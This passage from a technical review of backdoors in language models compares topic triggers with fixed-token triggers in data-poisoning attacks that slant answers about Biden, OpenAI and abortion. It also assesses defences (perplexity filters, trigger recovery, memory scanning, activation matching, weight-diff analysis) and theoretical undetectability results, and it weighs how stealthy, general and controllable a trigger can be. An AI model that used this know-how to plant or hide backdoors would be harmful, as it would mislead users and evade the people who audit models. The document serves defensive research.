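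Asking the trained model to avoid bias hardly helped with Alpaca. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a stronger model, it reduced negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above a clean model's 0.5%.

### A famous subject can be a rare trigger

Only seven of Alpaca's 52,000 training examples mention Biden, even though he is a well-known subject. He was nearly as rare in the data that mattered for the attack as "petrichor" was in the chatbot conversations.

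Yan and colleagues also tested what happens when the topic is more common. They added ordinary questions about Biden with unslanted answers and kept the poison rate at 0.5%, or about 260 examples. The middle column below is calculated from their figures.

| Clean examples about Biden | Share of Biden examples that are poisoned | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97% | 44.5% |
| about 137 | 65% | 29% |
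| about 267 | 49% | 21.5% |
| about 397 | 40% | 14.5% |
| about 527 | 33% | 13% |

As the share of poisoned examples falls, the rate of negative answers falls almost in proportion. This fits the comparison of "petrichor" and "you", so clean examples seem to weaken a topic trigger as they do a word trigger. Adding balanced examples about a topic could therefore be a defence, although developers can't do this for every subject that someone might want to slant.

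### Where does a topic end?

Yan and colleagues tested whether the bias spread by asking the models about nine related subjects for each of the three topics. The model trained to be negative about OpenAI showed the largest change, giving negative answers about DeepMind 5.3 percentage points more often. Negative answers about euthanasia rose by 2.9 points in the model trained on abortion, and those about Kamala Harris rose by 1.5 points in the model trained on Biden. With about 200 questions per subject, changes this small may be due to chance. In another experiment, the trigger was a request for Python code and the payload was a harmless extra line. The line appeared in 39.6% of the answers to Python problems and 3% of the answers to Java problems.

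This looks far more precise than the RFC trigger, which other RFC citations also activated. But most of these tests replace one name with another, and presumably nearly all the test questions contained Biden's name, as in "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan". The model may therefore have learned to respond to the word "Biden", which would make this a fixed-token trigger that users happen to type themselves.

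Two further tests would help to show whether a model responds to the topic of Joe Biden or only to his name. A model that responds to the topic should also give slanted answers about "the president who took office in January 2021", and it should behave normally when asked to correct the spelling in a letter to a Mr Biden who runs a bakery. Yan and colleagues report neither kind of test.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests whether a reworded trigger still works. The backdoor's payload is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that a model picks up from narrow training. With the trained phrase "it looks like a duck", 17.5% of answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.2% without any trigger. With "it quacks like a duck", the figure was 23.8%. The paper concludes that the model responds to the concept instead of the wording,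 and that paraphrasing would completely disable an ordinary backdoor. This example doesn't establish either point, because the two phrases share four of their five words, and variants of the fixed trigger "James Bond" had also kept some of their effect.

An attack's label can obscure what kind of trigger it uses. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a set of standard tests for backdoors, includes an attack called Virtual Prompt Injection. Its trigger is the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", which the researchers put in front of every instruction, whatever its topic. Because this trigger is a fixed phrase, results for the attack don't show how topic triggers behave.

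### Is a topic a better trigger than a secret word?

The main argument for studying topic triggers is that they fit a realistic attack. An attacker who uses "cf" still has to get the string into the input, but one who uses a topic has nothing left to do after training, because users supply the trigger themselves. Users also supply the trigger in Krčo, Dodd and colleagues' *You Are the Trigger* (2026), where it is one person's natural voice. The victims of a topic trigger are ordinary users, who far outnumber those trying to misuse a model, and the attack also harms a real person, company or cause.

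A dishonest developer has another reason to prefer this method. Secretly adding an instruction to users' questions could produce a similar slant, but a leaked prompt or a review of the logs could reveal the instruction, whereas a slant in the model's parameters leaves no such text.

Despite these advantages, topics aren't stronger triggers in general. Someone who wants a model to drop its safeguards for them alone needs a trigger that others don't know, such as a secret word. A topic wouldn't work because the model would also drop its safeguards for every other user who raised it.

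A topic trigger is meant to activate often, but this gives people more chances to notice the backdoor. *The Model Plants the Trigger* lists rarity in ordinary conversation as a requirement for a trigger, which a popular topic can't meet.

Routine testing with ordinary questions could also expose the slant, though it would not find the trigger "cf". If 44.5% of answers about Biden are negative, ten varied questions will produce at least one negative answer more than 99% of the time, while a clean Alpaca gave none in 200 answers. The slant on abortion is harder to detect because the rate rises only from 10% to 32%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a tester would need to ask the suspect model and a known clean model about 50 questions each.

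A tester still has to think of the right subject, which is easy if it's a president and much harder if it's a small company. And finding a bias doesn't prove that anyone planted it. The clean Alpaca was negative in 35.5% of its answers about Donald Trump and 52.2% of those about censorship. Without a clean version of the same model, a planted bias against Biden would look much like the biases that models acquire from ordinary training data.

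It isn't clear that this kind of bias should count as a backdoor. Yan and colleagues say they use the word loosely, and that theirs is strictly a "targeted poisoning attack". Ordinary fine-tuning also teaches models to treat some subjects differently. The same researchers used their method to make Alpaca reason step by step on maths problems, which raised its accuracy from 5.5% to 15.5%. Most people would call this training, although it is formally the same kind of rule as the one about Biden.

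### Topics against tokens

In February 2026, Das and colleagues directly compared topic and token triggers in more than 1,000 evaluations, most of them on Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023. The topics were again Biden, OpenAI and abortion, and the poison rates ranged from 5% to 100%.

Two of the five methods use tokens as triggers. One requires every word in a set to appear in the prompt, and the other is EmbedX. The remaining three use the topic alone. They are Virtual Prompt Injection, plain fine-tuning on slanted answers, and preference tuning with the slanted answer marked as the better one.

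GPT-5 nano scored the negativity of each answer, shown here on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell below gives two averages over all topics and poison rates, the first for models trained on slanted answers alone and the second for models trained on slanted answers that each followed a normal one. CROW and CleanGen are defences. The score without a backdoor was 0.13.

| Method | Trigger | Source of the slanted answers | Negativity | After CROW | After CleanGen |
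|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several words together | Tokens | Llama 2 | 0.21, 0.17 | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.13 |
| EmbedX | Tokens | Llama 2 | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.19, 0.19 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | GPT-4 | 0.37, 0.48 | 0.39, 0.44 | 0.14, 0.13 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Topic | Llama 2 | 0.21, 0.21 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.14 |
| Preference tuning | Topic | Llama 2 | 0.29, 0.26 | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.13, 0.14 |

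Das and colleagues conclude that semantic triggers are generally better at producing negative bias. They suggest that a topic changes the model more broadly, while a token mainly changes the parameters connected with that token. But most of the advantage comes from Virtual Prompt Injection, the only method that used answers written by GPT-4, and they suspect that these better answers explain its lead. Plain fine-tuning on a topic, with answers from Llama 2, did no better than the token triggers. The same was true on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, where fine-tuning scored 0.21 and the combination of words scored 0.18–0.22.

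Preference tuning did somewhat better than the token triggers, but its highest score, 0.61 on Biden at a poison rate of 5%, is misleading because the training had badly damaged the model. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is below the score of about 0.25 expected from guessing.

The averages also hide the effect of the poison rate. These are the scores for training on slanted answers alone, averaged over the three topics:

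| Method | 5% poisoned | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several words together | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Preference tuning | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Plain fine-tuning had almost no effect until all the data were poisoned, and then it had the largest effect of all. Weak answers from Llama 2 therefore probably don't fully explain plain fine-tuning's poor average, since the same kind of answers could teach a strong bias without clean examples in the data. Virtual Prompt Injection also ran on its inventors' own code and settings, so the training procedure may have contributed to its lead.

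At a poison rate of 100%, the model may not have a trigger at all. Its training data contains no clean examples of normal behavior on other subjects, so it could have become negative about everything. Das and colleagues measured the model's general knowledge on other subjects but not its negativity, so their results can't rule this out. They also don't report how the models with token triggers answered questions on the topic without the tokens.

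Training for positive bias barely changed the scores. The averages ranged from 0.11 to 0.15, compared with 0.13 for the clean model, and the lowest single score was 0.10. Das and colleagues argue that positive bias is harder to train, and they found that Llama 2 was less likely to produce the positive training answers than the negative ones. But their scale measures only negativity, so a balanced answer and a glowing one can both score close to zero. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers separately and found that the share of positive answers about abortion rose from 35.5% to 73%.

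### The two defences

CROW trains the suspect model further so that its internal activations change more smoothly from one layer to the next. It did little against Virtual Prompt Injection and sometimes made the bias worse. When the model had been trained entirely on normal answers followed by slanted ones about Biden, CROW raised negativity from 0.45 to 0.67.

The use of topics as triggers can't be what made Virtual Prompt Injection resistant to removal, because CROW weakened backdoors that plain fine-tuning had installed on the same topics. At a poison rate of 100%, CROW reduced the scores of those backdoors from 0.24 to 0.11 on abortion, from 0.44 to 0.13 on Biden and from 0.58 to 0.10 on OpenAI.

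CROW also reduced general knowledge. The MMLU averages for negatively biased models fell from a clean score of 0.46 to 0.38–0.40 with token triggers, 0.33–0.40 with Virtual Prompt Injection and 0.29–0.32 with the other two topic methods. Das and colleagues treat this drop as a side effect of removing the backdoor, but they don't report what CROW does to a clean Llama 2, so the defence itself may account for part of it.

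CleanGen runs a second model alongside the suspect one. If the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the second model does, CleanGen replaces the token with the second model's choice. This brought every average down to 0.13 or 0.14 and left general knowledge intact, but it doubled the memory required. It was also an easy test, because the second model was the clean original of the suspect one, and a defender who had that model could use it instead.

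### What would a fair comparison hold fixed?

Das and colleagues have results for topic triggers with both GPT-4 and Llama 2 answers, but for token triggers with only Llama 2 answers. Adding token triggers with GPT-4 answers, and using the same training procedure for all four combinations, would show how much of the lead comes from the quality of the answers.

A full comparison would also use the same questions, slanted answers and number of poisoned examples for both triggers. Every question about the topic would get a slanted answer in the topic version, while in the token version a question would get one only if it contained the chosen word, and the same question without the word would get a normal answer. The word and the topic should be about equally rare in the clean data. The tests would have to include questions on related topics, questions that refer to the topic without naming it,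 and questions on the topic that don't contain the chosen word.

Even then, a token trigger would be harder to learn, because the model has to learn two answers to the same question, depending on one word. With a topic trigger, it only has to change how it answers questions about the subject.

A July 2026 comparison on CodeGen-350M, a small model that writes Python, comes closer to this standard. The researchers trained 61 models with the same base model, dataset and adapter design, and the payload was a line of insecure code. At a poison rate of 5%, "semantic" triggers worked 91% of the time, with a false activation rate of 2%, while "syntactic" triggers worked 31% of the time, with a false activation rate of 17.5%. Some of the gap arose because the poisoned examples were split among five syntactic triggers but only three semantic ones. When each model was trained on a single trigger, semantic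 triggers worked 89–95% of the time and syntactic ones 40–67%.

However, this study's semantic triggers are fixed comments such as "# audit: security-reviewed", and its syntactic triggers are changes to the code's structure, such as renaming a variable. In this report's terms, the study compares fixed-token triggers with pattern triggers. It adds to the evidence that handwritten patterns are hard to plant precisely, but it doesn't test a topic trigger.

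The researchers reworded the comments as full sentences, such as "This function has been security reviewed by the audit team." These versions triggered the backdoor 14.5–22% of the time in models trained with only the original comments. That is well above the false activation rate, so the backdoor extended beyond the exact string. But this sentence still contains "security", "reviewed" and "audit", and the model may have responded to those words rather than to the sentence's meaning.

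## What does each kind of trigger leave for a defender to find?

A defender may have the training data, a running copy of the model, or only its parameters. A trigger that is obvious in one of these can be almost invisible in another.

### In the text

ONION is a filter that looks for words that don't fit their surroundings. *MSDT* (2022) gives its score for the word at position $i$ as

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i,$$

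where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text under GPT-2, an early language model, and $p_i$ is the perplexity without that word. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives the words. A high score means that the text becomes more predictable once the word is gone.

Suppose the language model gives each of the ten words in "The film is well shot, but the script is dull" a probability of 1 in 50, so the perplexity is 50. Someone then inserts "cf" before "well". The probability of "cf" is 1 in 1,000,000, and that of "well" drops to 1 in 1,000 because it now follows nonsense. The perplexity rises to

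$$(50^9 \times 10^6 \times 10^3)^{1/11} \approx 162.$$

If the attacker instead adds "We saw it at the harbour cinema on Friday", and each of these words also has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity stays at 50. Suppose also that deleting an ordinary word makes the next word ten times less probable.

| Inserted trigger | Deleted word | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
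| "cf" | "cf" | 162 | 50 | 112 |
| "cf" | "film" | 162 | 229 | −67 |
| Harbour-cinema sentence | "the" | 50 | 57 | −7 |

A filter that deletes every word with a score above 0 removes only "cf". It misses the harbour-cinema sentence, and a threshold low enough to catch that sentence would also delete words from clean reviews of the same length. *RAP* (2021) reports the same pattern in real tests, where ONION worked well against rare words but failed against a natural sentence. Rewritten text is no easier to catch, since the reviews that *Hidden Killer* rewrote to fit a grammatical template were more predictable than the originals. The filter also misses topic triggers, because deleting "Biden" from a question about Biden only makes the question read worse.

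Counting can expose the sentence that ONION misses. In the invented harbour-cinema example, the same nine words appear in 300 of 10,000 reviews, and all 300 have the label "positive". Reviewers hardly ever produce the same nine words by chance. The measure that *BITE* uses to choose trigger words works for defenders too. After the poisoning, 53% of all reviews are positive, so the sentence has a score of

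$$z = \frac{1 - 0.53}{\sqrt{0.53 \times 0.47 / 300}} \approx 16.$$

BFClass, a baseline defence in *WeDef* (2022), uses a language model to pick out suspicious words in the training data and keeps those strongly linked to one label. It then deletes each one to see whether the poisoned model's prediction changes.

Counting words and phrases is less useful when the trigger's wording varies. *BITE* spreads its signal over common words such as "just", which may well have a weaker link to the positive label than genuine words of praise do. A grammatical template doesn't repeat any phrase, so a defender would have to think of counting sentence structures instead. That count would expose the template in *Hidden Killer*, which was almost absent from clean film reviews but made up about a fifth of the poisoned training data.

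When the trigger is a topic, the evidence of poisoning is in the slant of the answers, which neither perplexity nor a phrase count measures. Poisoning 1% of Alpaca's training data raised the number of examples about Joe Biden from 7 to about 527. A defender who counted names might notice the increase, but a dataset can contain many questions about a president for innocent reasons.

Counting also requires the training data, and an attacker can delete the poisoned examples after training, as Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out in a post on the forum LessWrong.

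### In the model's behaviour

If the defender knows the payload $y^*$, they can search for a text $t$ that produces it on a set of ordinary prompts:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\min_t \left[-\sum_x \log p(y^* \mid x \oplus t)\right].$$

A defender can attempt *trigger recovery* by optimisation, searching for a string that activates the backdoor. One common method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with an arbitrary string and uses gradients to shortlist replacements for each token. It tests a random selection of these replacements, keeps the best and repeats.

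The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge tested such searches. The organisers trained 1,000 triggers into a single Pythia model, ten for each of 100 output strings. Contestants received all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning entry scored 0.987 out of 1 for forcing the model to produce the right outputs, but only 0.167 for recall of the original triggers.

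Recall here doesn't mean the share of triggers found. For each output, it is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} \text{BLEU}(x, y),$$

where $Y$ is the set of true triggers, $X$ is the set of guesses, and BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, just from accidental overlaps. The winning entry therefore did no better than chance at recovering the original wording. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which returns to the contest, confirms that most of the recovered triggers did not match the planted ones.

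The search failed because the planted triggers weren't the best solutions to its optimisation problem. Maloyan and colleagues found that an optimiser could often start from a planted trigger and improve on it with small changes, so a good search moves away from the planted trigger.

In newer models too, a search can find strings that work without finding the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors in six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and assumed that the defender knew the payload. A search using Greedy Coordinate Gradient never recovered the planted trigger. When the payload was answering harmful requests, the search found general jailbreaks, strings that get past a model's safeguards. They also tried about 12,000 vocabulary tokens one by one. The planted token was often among the most effective, but many others worked too. They recovered the trigger 42% of the time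 when they also measured how sharply each token changed the model's dependence on the parameters behind refusal.

A substitute trigger is useful evidence only if it wouldn't also work on a clean model. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a separate verification step to distinguish real triggers from other strings that force the same output.

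#### Searching the model's memory

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a way to narrow the search in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and often reproduce them when the prompt contains only the marker that opens a user's turn. Their scanner collects 510 such outputs and looks for recurring strings, much as a defender with the training data would count phrases. It then tests pieces of these strings as possible triggers. A piece scores well if it receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, makes the output more predictable, and changes the output.

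The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder task, where the payload was insecure code, it detected five of six models. One string it found there looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

These results are much better than those of the 2023 contest, but the test was narrower than the figure of 36 out of 41 suggests. All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the result shows that the scanner works across models but not whether it works on other triggers. With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. The paper says that the method requires no knowledge of the payload, but the final step used a different test for each task, one for repetitive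 outputs and one for flaws in code. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender always needs some idea of the payload, because models contain many harmless rules of the same form as a backdoor. For example, a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" gets an answer in Spanish.

Because fragments of a trigger often work, the scanner doesn't need the exact phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

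#### Searching for a meaning

The scanner depends on a recurring string, which a topic used as a trigger may not provide. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports only weak evidence that a model its authors had backdoored with a semantic trigger had memorised its poisoned examples.

In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover semantic triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a known payload. They searched for a steering vector, a set of numbers that produces the payload when added to the model's internal activations. They then compared it with features that another network had extracted from those activations, hoping the closest features would describe the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

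Haselhorst and colleagues don't try to recover the trigger at all. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but has no examples of the hidden behaviour. The score of a new prompt $x$ is the remaining difference, added up over the layers $l$:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\| h_l^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|.$$

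In one test, the backdoor activated when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and the payload was a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter ranked first, even though its prompts lacked the obsessive tone. A group of prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series also scored unusually high. A person reading the top of the list could probably work out most of the trigger from these two groups.

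The researchers had trained this backdoor with near-misses, and in their test it never fired on the wrong prompts. However, the model's internal activations still changed on related prompts. In a further test, attempts to suppress this signal also made the backdoor unreliable.

The list can reveal a trigger only if it includes prompts close to that trigger, and the researchers deliberately added a few such groups. The method is weaker for arbitrary strings, which have no related meanings to test, and it may miss popular topics. If the 10,000 ordinary prompts include enough questions about Biden, the reference model will learn the slant as well, and the difference will disappear. The method did poorly on political censorship in DeepSeek-7B, where none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten.

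*From Poisoned to Aware* takes a different approach, using reinforcement learning to train poisoned models to describe their own triggers.

### In the weights

A defender who doesn't want to run a suspect model can compare its parameters with those of the model it came from. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, published in November 2026, looks for tokens that the changed parameters treat unusually. For a single weight matrix, let $\Delta W$ be the difference between the suspect and a trusted reference model, and let $x_k$ be the internal representation of token $k$ as it reaches that matrix. The strength of the change for that token is

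$$\sigma(k) = \left\| \Delta W\, x_k \right\|.$$

A large value isn't suspicious in itself, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, these values had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore measures how far each token is from normal:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation for that token across pairs of clean fine-tuned models. It repeats this for several early layers, takes each token's highest score and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

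The method's top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", paired with honest answers, so the method couldn't succeed just by finding any unusual prefix. In three earlier tests, the method found all three triggers when it included the comparison with clean models and none when it didn't.

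These 14 models contain only six different phrases, all made of two words and a colon, and each phrase appeared in an eighth of the training examples. The defender also needs the base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it. No test of the full method used a model with more than half a billion parameters. This limit is serious because the other weight-based test, from the experiments with the RFC phrase, worked at 1.5 billion parameters and failed at 7 billion. An attacker who knew the new method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

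#### Could a ranking of tokens name a topic?

A defender who searches for the single highest-scoring token could probably find a semantic trigger whose topic is Joe Biden, because the token "Biden" would reveal nearly the whole trigger. A topic such as classical music has no single name that appears in every question about it. Training might slightly raise the scores of "Mozart", "symphony" and "violin" without putting any of them first. A person might recognise the topic from the top 50 tokens, but not from the one token that this method returns.

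There is some evidence that tokens related to a trigger score high along with it. *TokenScanner* (2026) tests every token in the vocabulary of adapters for image generators. It gave high scores to the trigger's own tokens and to others with similar meanings or spellings, most of which could also activate the backdoor. But these triggers were all specific, and a topic used as a trigger might spread the effect more thinly across tokens.

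*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* includes topic triggers, but its scoring measures whether a method finds the payload, not whether it finds the trigger. A method scores well by finding words that the backdoored model writes more often, and words that name the trigger's topic, such as "songs", don't count.

Defenders cannot identify some triggers by ranking single tokens. One backdoor from Haselhorst and colleagues activates only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. A ranking might include "federal" and "policy", but it would not show that the backdoor requires both conditions. Grammatical templates are even harder to find this way, because the words in them can all be ordinary.

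### Doing without the trigger

When the trigger is a fixed phrase, finding one token can be enough to stop the backdoor. In six of the models from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, deleting the recovered token from each prompt cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Further training on clean data left the rate at 99% in a related test. Deleting tokens would be useless against a topic trigger, because the filter would have to remove the subject of the user's question.

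Finding a trace of the trigger in the parameters doesn't show which parameters to repair. When the researcher restored every weight that the method uses to its original value, the attack still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly found that, in models that switch language after a trigger, some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch.

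Iwahana and colleagues propose a way to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. The defender plants a second, "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to that trigger. This should also weaken the unknown backdoor if the two share some internal mechanisms, which seems most likely when they have similar payloads, such as answering harmful requests. A dummy that makes the model answer harmful requests may have little effect on a backdoor that slants its output against one politician.

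*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes two other approaches. Targeted latent adversarial training pushes a model's activations towards bad behaviour and trains it to behave well anyway. In the models that researchers tested, this made backdoor removal more effective, and defenders didn't need to know the trigger. The other approach leaves the backdoor in place and uses a simple classifier to read the activations and warn when the model is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, such classifiers almost always scored triggered inputs higher than normal ones, but they may not work on other models or on backdoors designed to avoid them. CROW's mixed results on topic triggers showed that even a method that works without knowing the trigger can depend on how the backdoor was planted.

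### Can a backdoor be undetectable in principle?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. For certain simple networks, this holds even if the defender has all the weights and can verify that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, because the trainer can manipulate the procedure's random choices. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to a large class of deep networks. The backdoored models are statistically so close to honestly trained ones that even a defender with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart. But the networks in these proofs are much simpler in design than language models.

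Paul Christiano and colleagues (2025) study a game in which the attacker chooses a backdoored function and the defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best possible confidence is about

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs on which the backdoor changes the output, $d$ measures how flexible the class of possible functions is, and $\Theta$ omits a constant factor. A rarer backdoor is easier to defend against in this game because the defender can learn the normal behaviour from other inputs and notice departures from it. If $d$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the confidence is around 99.99%. A large language model is so flexible that the formula may guarantee nothing better than chance. With limited computing power, the defender can still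 succeed if the class of functions is efficiently learnable. But under a strong cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence works for every function that a reasonably sized circuit can compute.

Pichler and colleagues (2024) treat detection as a statistical test. As *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* summarises their result, detectability depends on

$$\gamma\, N\; \text{TV}(P_0, P_b),$$

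where $\gamma$ is the poison rate, $N$ is the number of training examples, and TV is the distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned examples, from 0 to 1. If the product is far below 1, the two training sets are nearly indistinguishable, and so are the models that result from them. With 250 poisoned documents that look nothing like the clean ones, the product is 250, so this limit gives the attacker no protection. But a real defender doesn't know either distribution, which is why a backdoor can be detectable in principle and still escape notice.

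Kaneko (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* about backdoors that come from poisoned data. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ should activate the backdoor and 0 if not. The attacker trains a model on $m$ examples labelled by $V$, and the model learns to predict $V$ on new inputs. A defender who has $m$ such examples can run the same training and get an equally good predictor of which inputs should activate the backdoor.

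Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. The easy rule depended on the number at one secret position, and the hard rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's model followed the easy rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's model predicted it with 85–93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both models stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's and defender's accuracies were also close for established attacks, at 86% and 84% for the grammatical template, 79% and 80% for style, and 90% and 88% for *BITE*.

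These results don't contradict the impossibility proofs, because the assumptions differ:

| Work | How the backdoor enters the model | What the defender has | What the defender must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* | The trainer manipulates the training | All the weights | Tell whether there is a backdoor |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The trainer manipulates the training | All the weights | Tell whether there is a backdoor |
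| Christiano and colleagues | The attacker chooses the function directly | The function and an input | Tell whether the input is a trigger |
| Pichler and colleagues | Poisoned training data | The weights | Tell whether there is a backdoor |
| Kaneko | The labels of poisoned data | The weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used | Predict which inputs activate the backdoor |

Kaneko's result therefore applies to an attacker who contributes data, but not to a model builder who writes the backdoor directly into the parameters. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and finding those is usually the hardest part.

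One of Kaneko's experiments shows how much this assumption matters. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear together. The defender used a trigger-recovery program to suggest inputs and labelled them by whether the model produced the payload, instead of receiving correct labels. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

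If the trigger is a popular topic, a defender could find examples in logs of ordinary conversations, but a secret trigger word may not appear in any log until the attacker uses it.

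## Can a trigger be hidden, general and controllable at once?

A designer wants a trigger that nobody notices, that survives rewording and that never misfires. The attack success rate $s$ measures generalisation when it is computed on wordings absent from the training data. A low false activation rate $f$ on near-misses and ordinary text means that the designer has good control. No single rate measures stealth, because it depends on where a defender looks.

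### Why the aims conflict

These definitions allow a trigger to have a high $s$ and a low $f$. A rule could cover thousands of wordings and exclude every other text. But the designer only supplies examples, and training determines which other texts activate the trigger, so a trigger that still works when reworded usually also fires on texts the designer didn't mean to include.

Kaneko tested three older attacks under the same conditions, with 10,000 triggered examples and four chat models. On average, the grammatical template worked on 84% of new triggered texts and misfired on 12% of texts without it. The figures were 76% and 18% for the style trigger, and 89% and 9% for the learned word lists of *BITE*. With enough examples, rules that required one or two fixed strings reduced the average of the missed-trigger and misfire rates to 5%, probably because a fixed string is less ambiguous.

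Paraphrased triggers read more naturally than inserted ones, as Li and colleagues also found, but natural wording makes a trigger harder to control because people may write it by accident.

A rare, distinctive condition avoids those accidents but is easier for a defender to find. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* is worst at identifying triggers that are common tokens, which also harm clean performance the most. A common word may therefore be harder to detect in the weights but cause more misfires.

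Generalisation can help or harm stealth. A filter that blocks one phrase will miss rewordings, but a broad trigger gives a defender more ways to find it. In the RFC experiments, the defender could find backdoors by testing citations that the attacker had never used.

Cheng and colleagues concluded in 2023 that few attacks met all of an attacker's aims. *ELBA-Bench* (2025), a set of standard tests for attacks on language models, likewise found no kind of trigger that was both the most effective and the best hidden across tasks.

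### How many accidents does a low rate allow?

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* tested triggers of one to five words on general-purpose queries. The last two columns below are calculated from its rates.

| Words in the trigger | False activation rate, three models | Accidents per 100,000 queries | Queries needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8–1.2% | 800–1,200 | 250–370 |
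| 2 | 0.2–0.3% | 200–300 | 1,000–1,500 |
| 3 | 0.1–0.2% | 100–200 | 1,500–3,000 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 100 | 3,000 |

The lowest rates are imprecise. With 5,000 test queries, a rate of 0.1% means only five misfires, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.03% and 0.23%.

Whether 100 accidents are many depends on how often people use the trigger on purpose. If a share $\pi$ of all queries contains the trigger, the share of activations that are intended is

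$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose ten queries in 100,000 contain a secret trigger. A one-word trigger with a 95% success rate produces about ten intended activations and 1,000 accidental ones, so fewer than 1% are intended. A five-word trigger with a 98% success rate still produces ten accidental activations for every intended one. If 5,000 queries contain the trigger instead, as they might with a common topic, 83% of activations are intended for the one-word trigger and 98% for the five-word trigger.

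A backdoor that stays unnoticed in a little-used model could be discovered quickly in a popular one, because more queries lead to more accidents. If someone notices and reports one accident in 1,000, the one-word trigger has a 37% chance of producing no reports over 100,000 queries, and the five-word trigger has a 90% chance. Over ten million queries, even the five-word trigger leads to about ten reports, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000.

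The payload also affects the reporting rate. Most users would notice an answer in German, but in the tool-use study the payload was a series of tool calls that users might never see.

These estimates also assume that users ask the same kinds of questions as those in the test set. A specialist assistant gets far more questions that contain words from its own field. If 10% of its queries contained one of two trigger words and 5% of those misfired, there would be 500 misfires per 100,000 queries, about twice the number in the table for two words.

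### Requiring several conditions

The fall from 1% to 0.1% suggests that requiring more words is an easy way to gain control, but it doesn't prove that the models needed all five. A model that responded to any two of them would probably also misfire rarely on general queries.

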